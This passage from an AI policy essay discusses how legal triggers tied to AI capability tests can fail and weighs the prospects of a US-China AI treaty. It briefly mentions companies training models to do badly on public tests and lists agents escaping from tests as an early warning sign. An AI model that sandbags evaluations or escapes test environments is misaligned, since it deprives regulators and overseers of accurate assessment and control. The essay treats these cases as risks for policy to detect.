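Precise triggers can fail because people dispute the measurement. Suppose a rule applies when a model succeeds in at least 5 of 10 runs. A model with a true success rate of 50 percent would escape the rule 38 percent of the time, while a model with a rate of 35 percent would trigger it about a quarter of the time. More runs would reduce these errors, but companies could still dispute the choice of tasks. They could also train a model to do badly on a public test, which is one reason Lifland and colleagues want some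 tests to be private.

Some triggers depend on facts that only the company knows, such as how much of its research is done by AI. A law could require companies to keep standard records and let auditors inspect them. It could also use several indicators, so that a company would have to manipulate all of them to avoid the rule.

Officials may also fail to act when a trigger is met. American bank regulators let insolvent savings institutions stay open for years in the 1980s, partly because closing them was unpopular. In 1991 Congress set capital levels at which regulators must act, and a bank that falls to the lowest level normally has to close within 90 days. The rule reduced regulators' freedom to delay, but it didn't prevent large losses after 2008. The Government Accountability Office found that a bank's capital often falls only after the bank is in serious trouble.

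An AI law could make delay harder by putting a restriction into effect automatically unless a minister publishes reasons for cancelling it within a week. The triggers should include signs that come before harm, such as agents escaping from tests, as well as deaths or damage. Automatic rules will sometimes stop a safe model, so they need short time limits and a quick appeal.

### Doubts about a treaty with China

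Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the AI security company Gladstone AI, interviewed senior arms-control negotiators and reported that they don't expect a treaty between the United States and China. Jeremie Harris told the podcast host Liron Shapira that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it, which takes two thirds of the senators voting. He added that the United States can't yet confidently verify that China has stopped development.

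The brothers instead expect that an AI accident will kill many people and that Trump will then negotiate directly with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. They want the United States to have enforcement tools ready when that happens. But a disaster could just as easily make the two governments blame each other.

The doubts are a serious problem for MIRI's treaty, which Scher and colleagues themselves say lacks the necessary political will. They matter less for smaller agreements. A president can make some international commitments without the Senate, though the next president can usually drop them just as easily. The Institute for Progress wants the two governments to use their existing AI dialogue to write shared guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them.

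Any of these agreements would also need domestic law. If Trump promised Xi that American companies would stop their largest training runs, he would have no clear power to make them stop.
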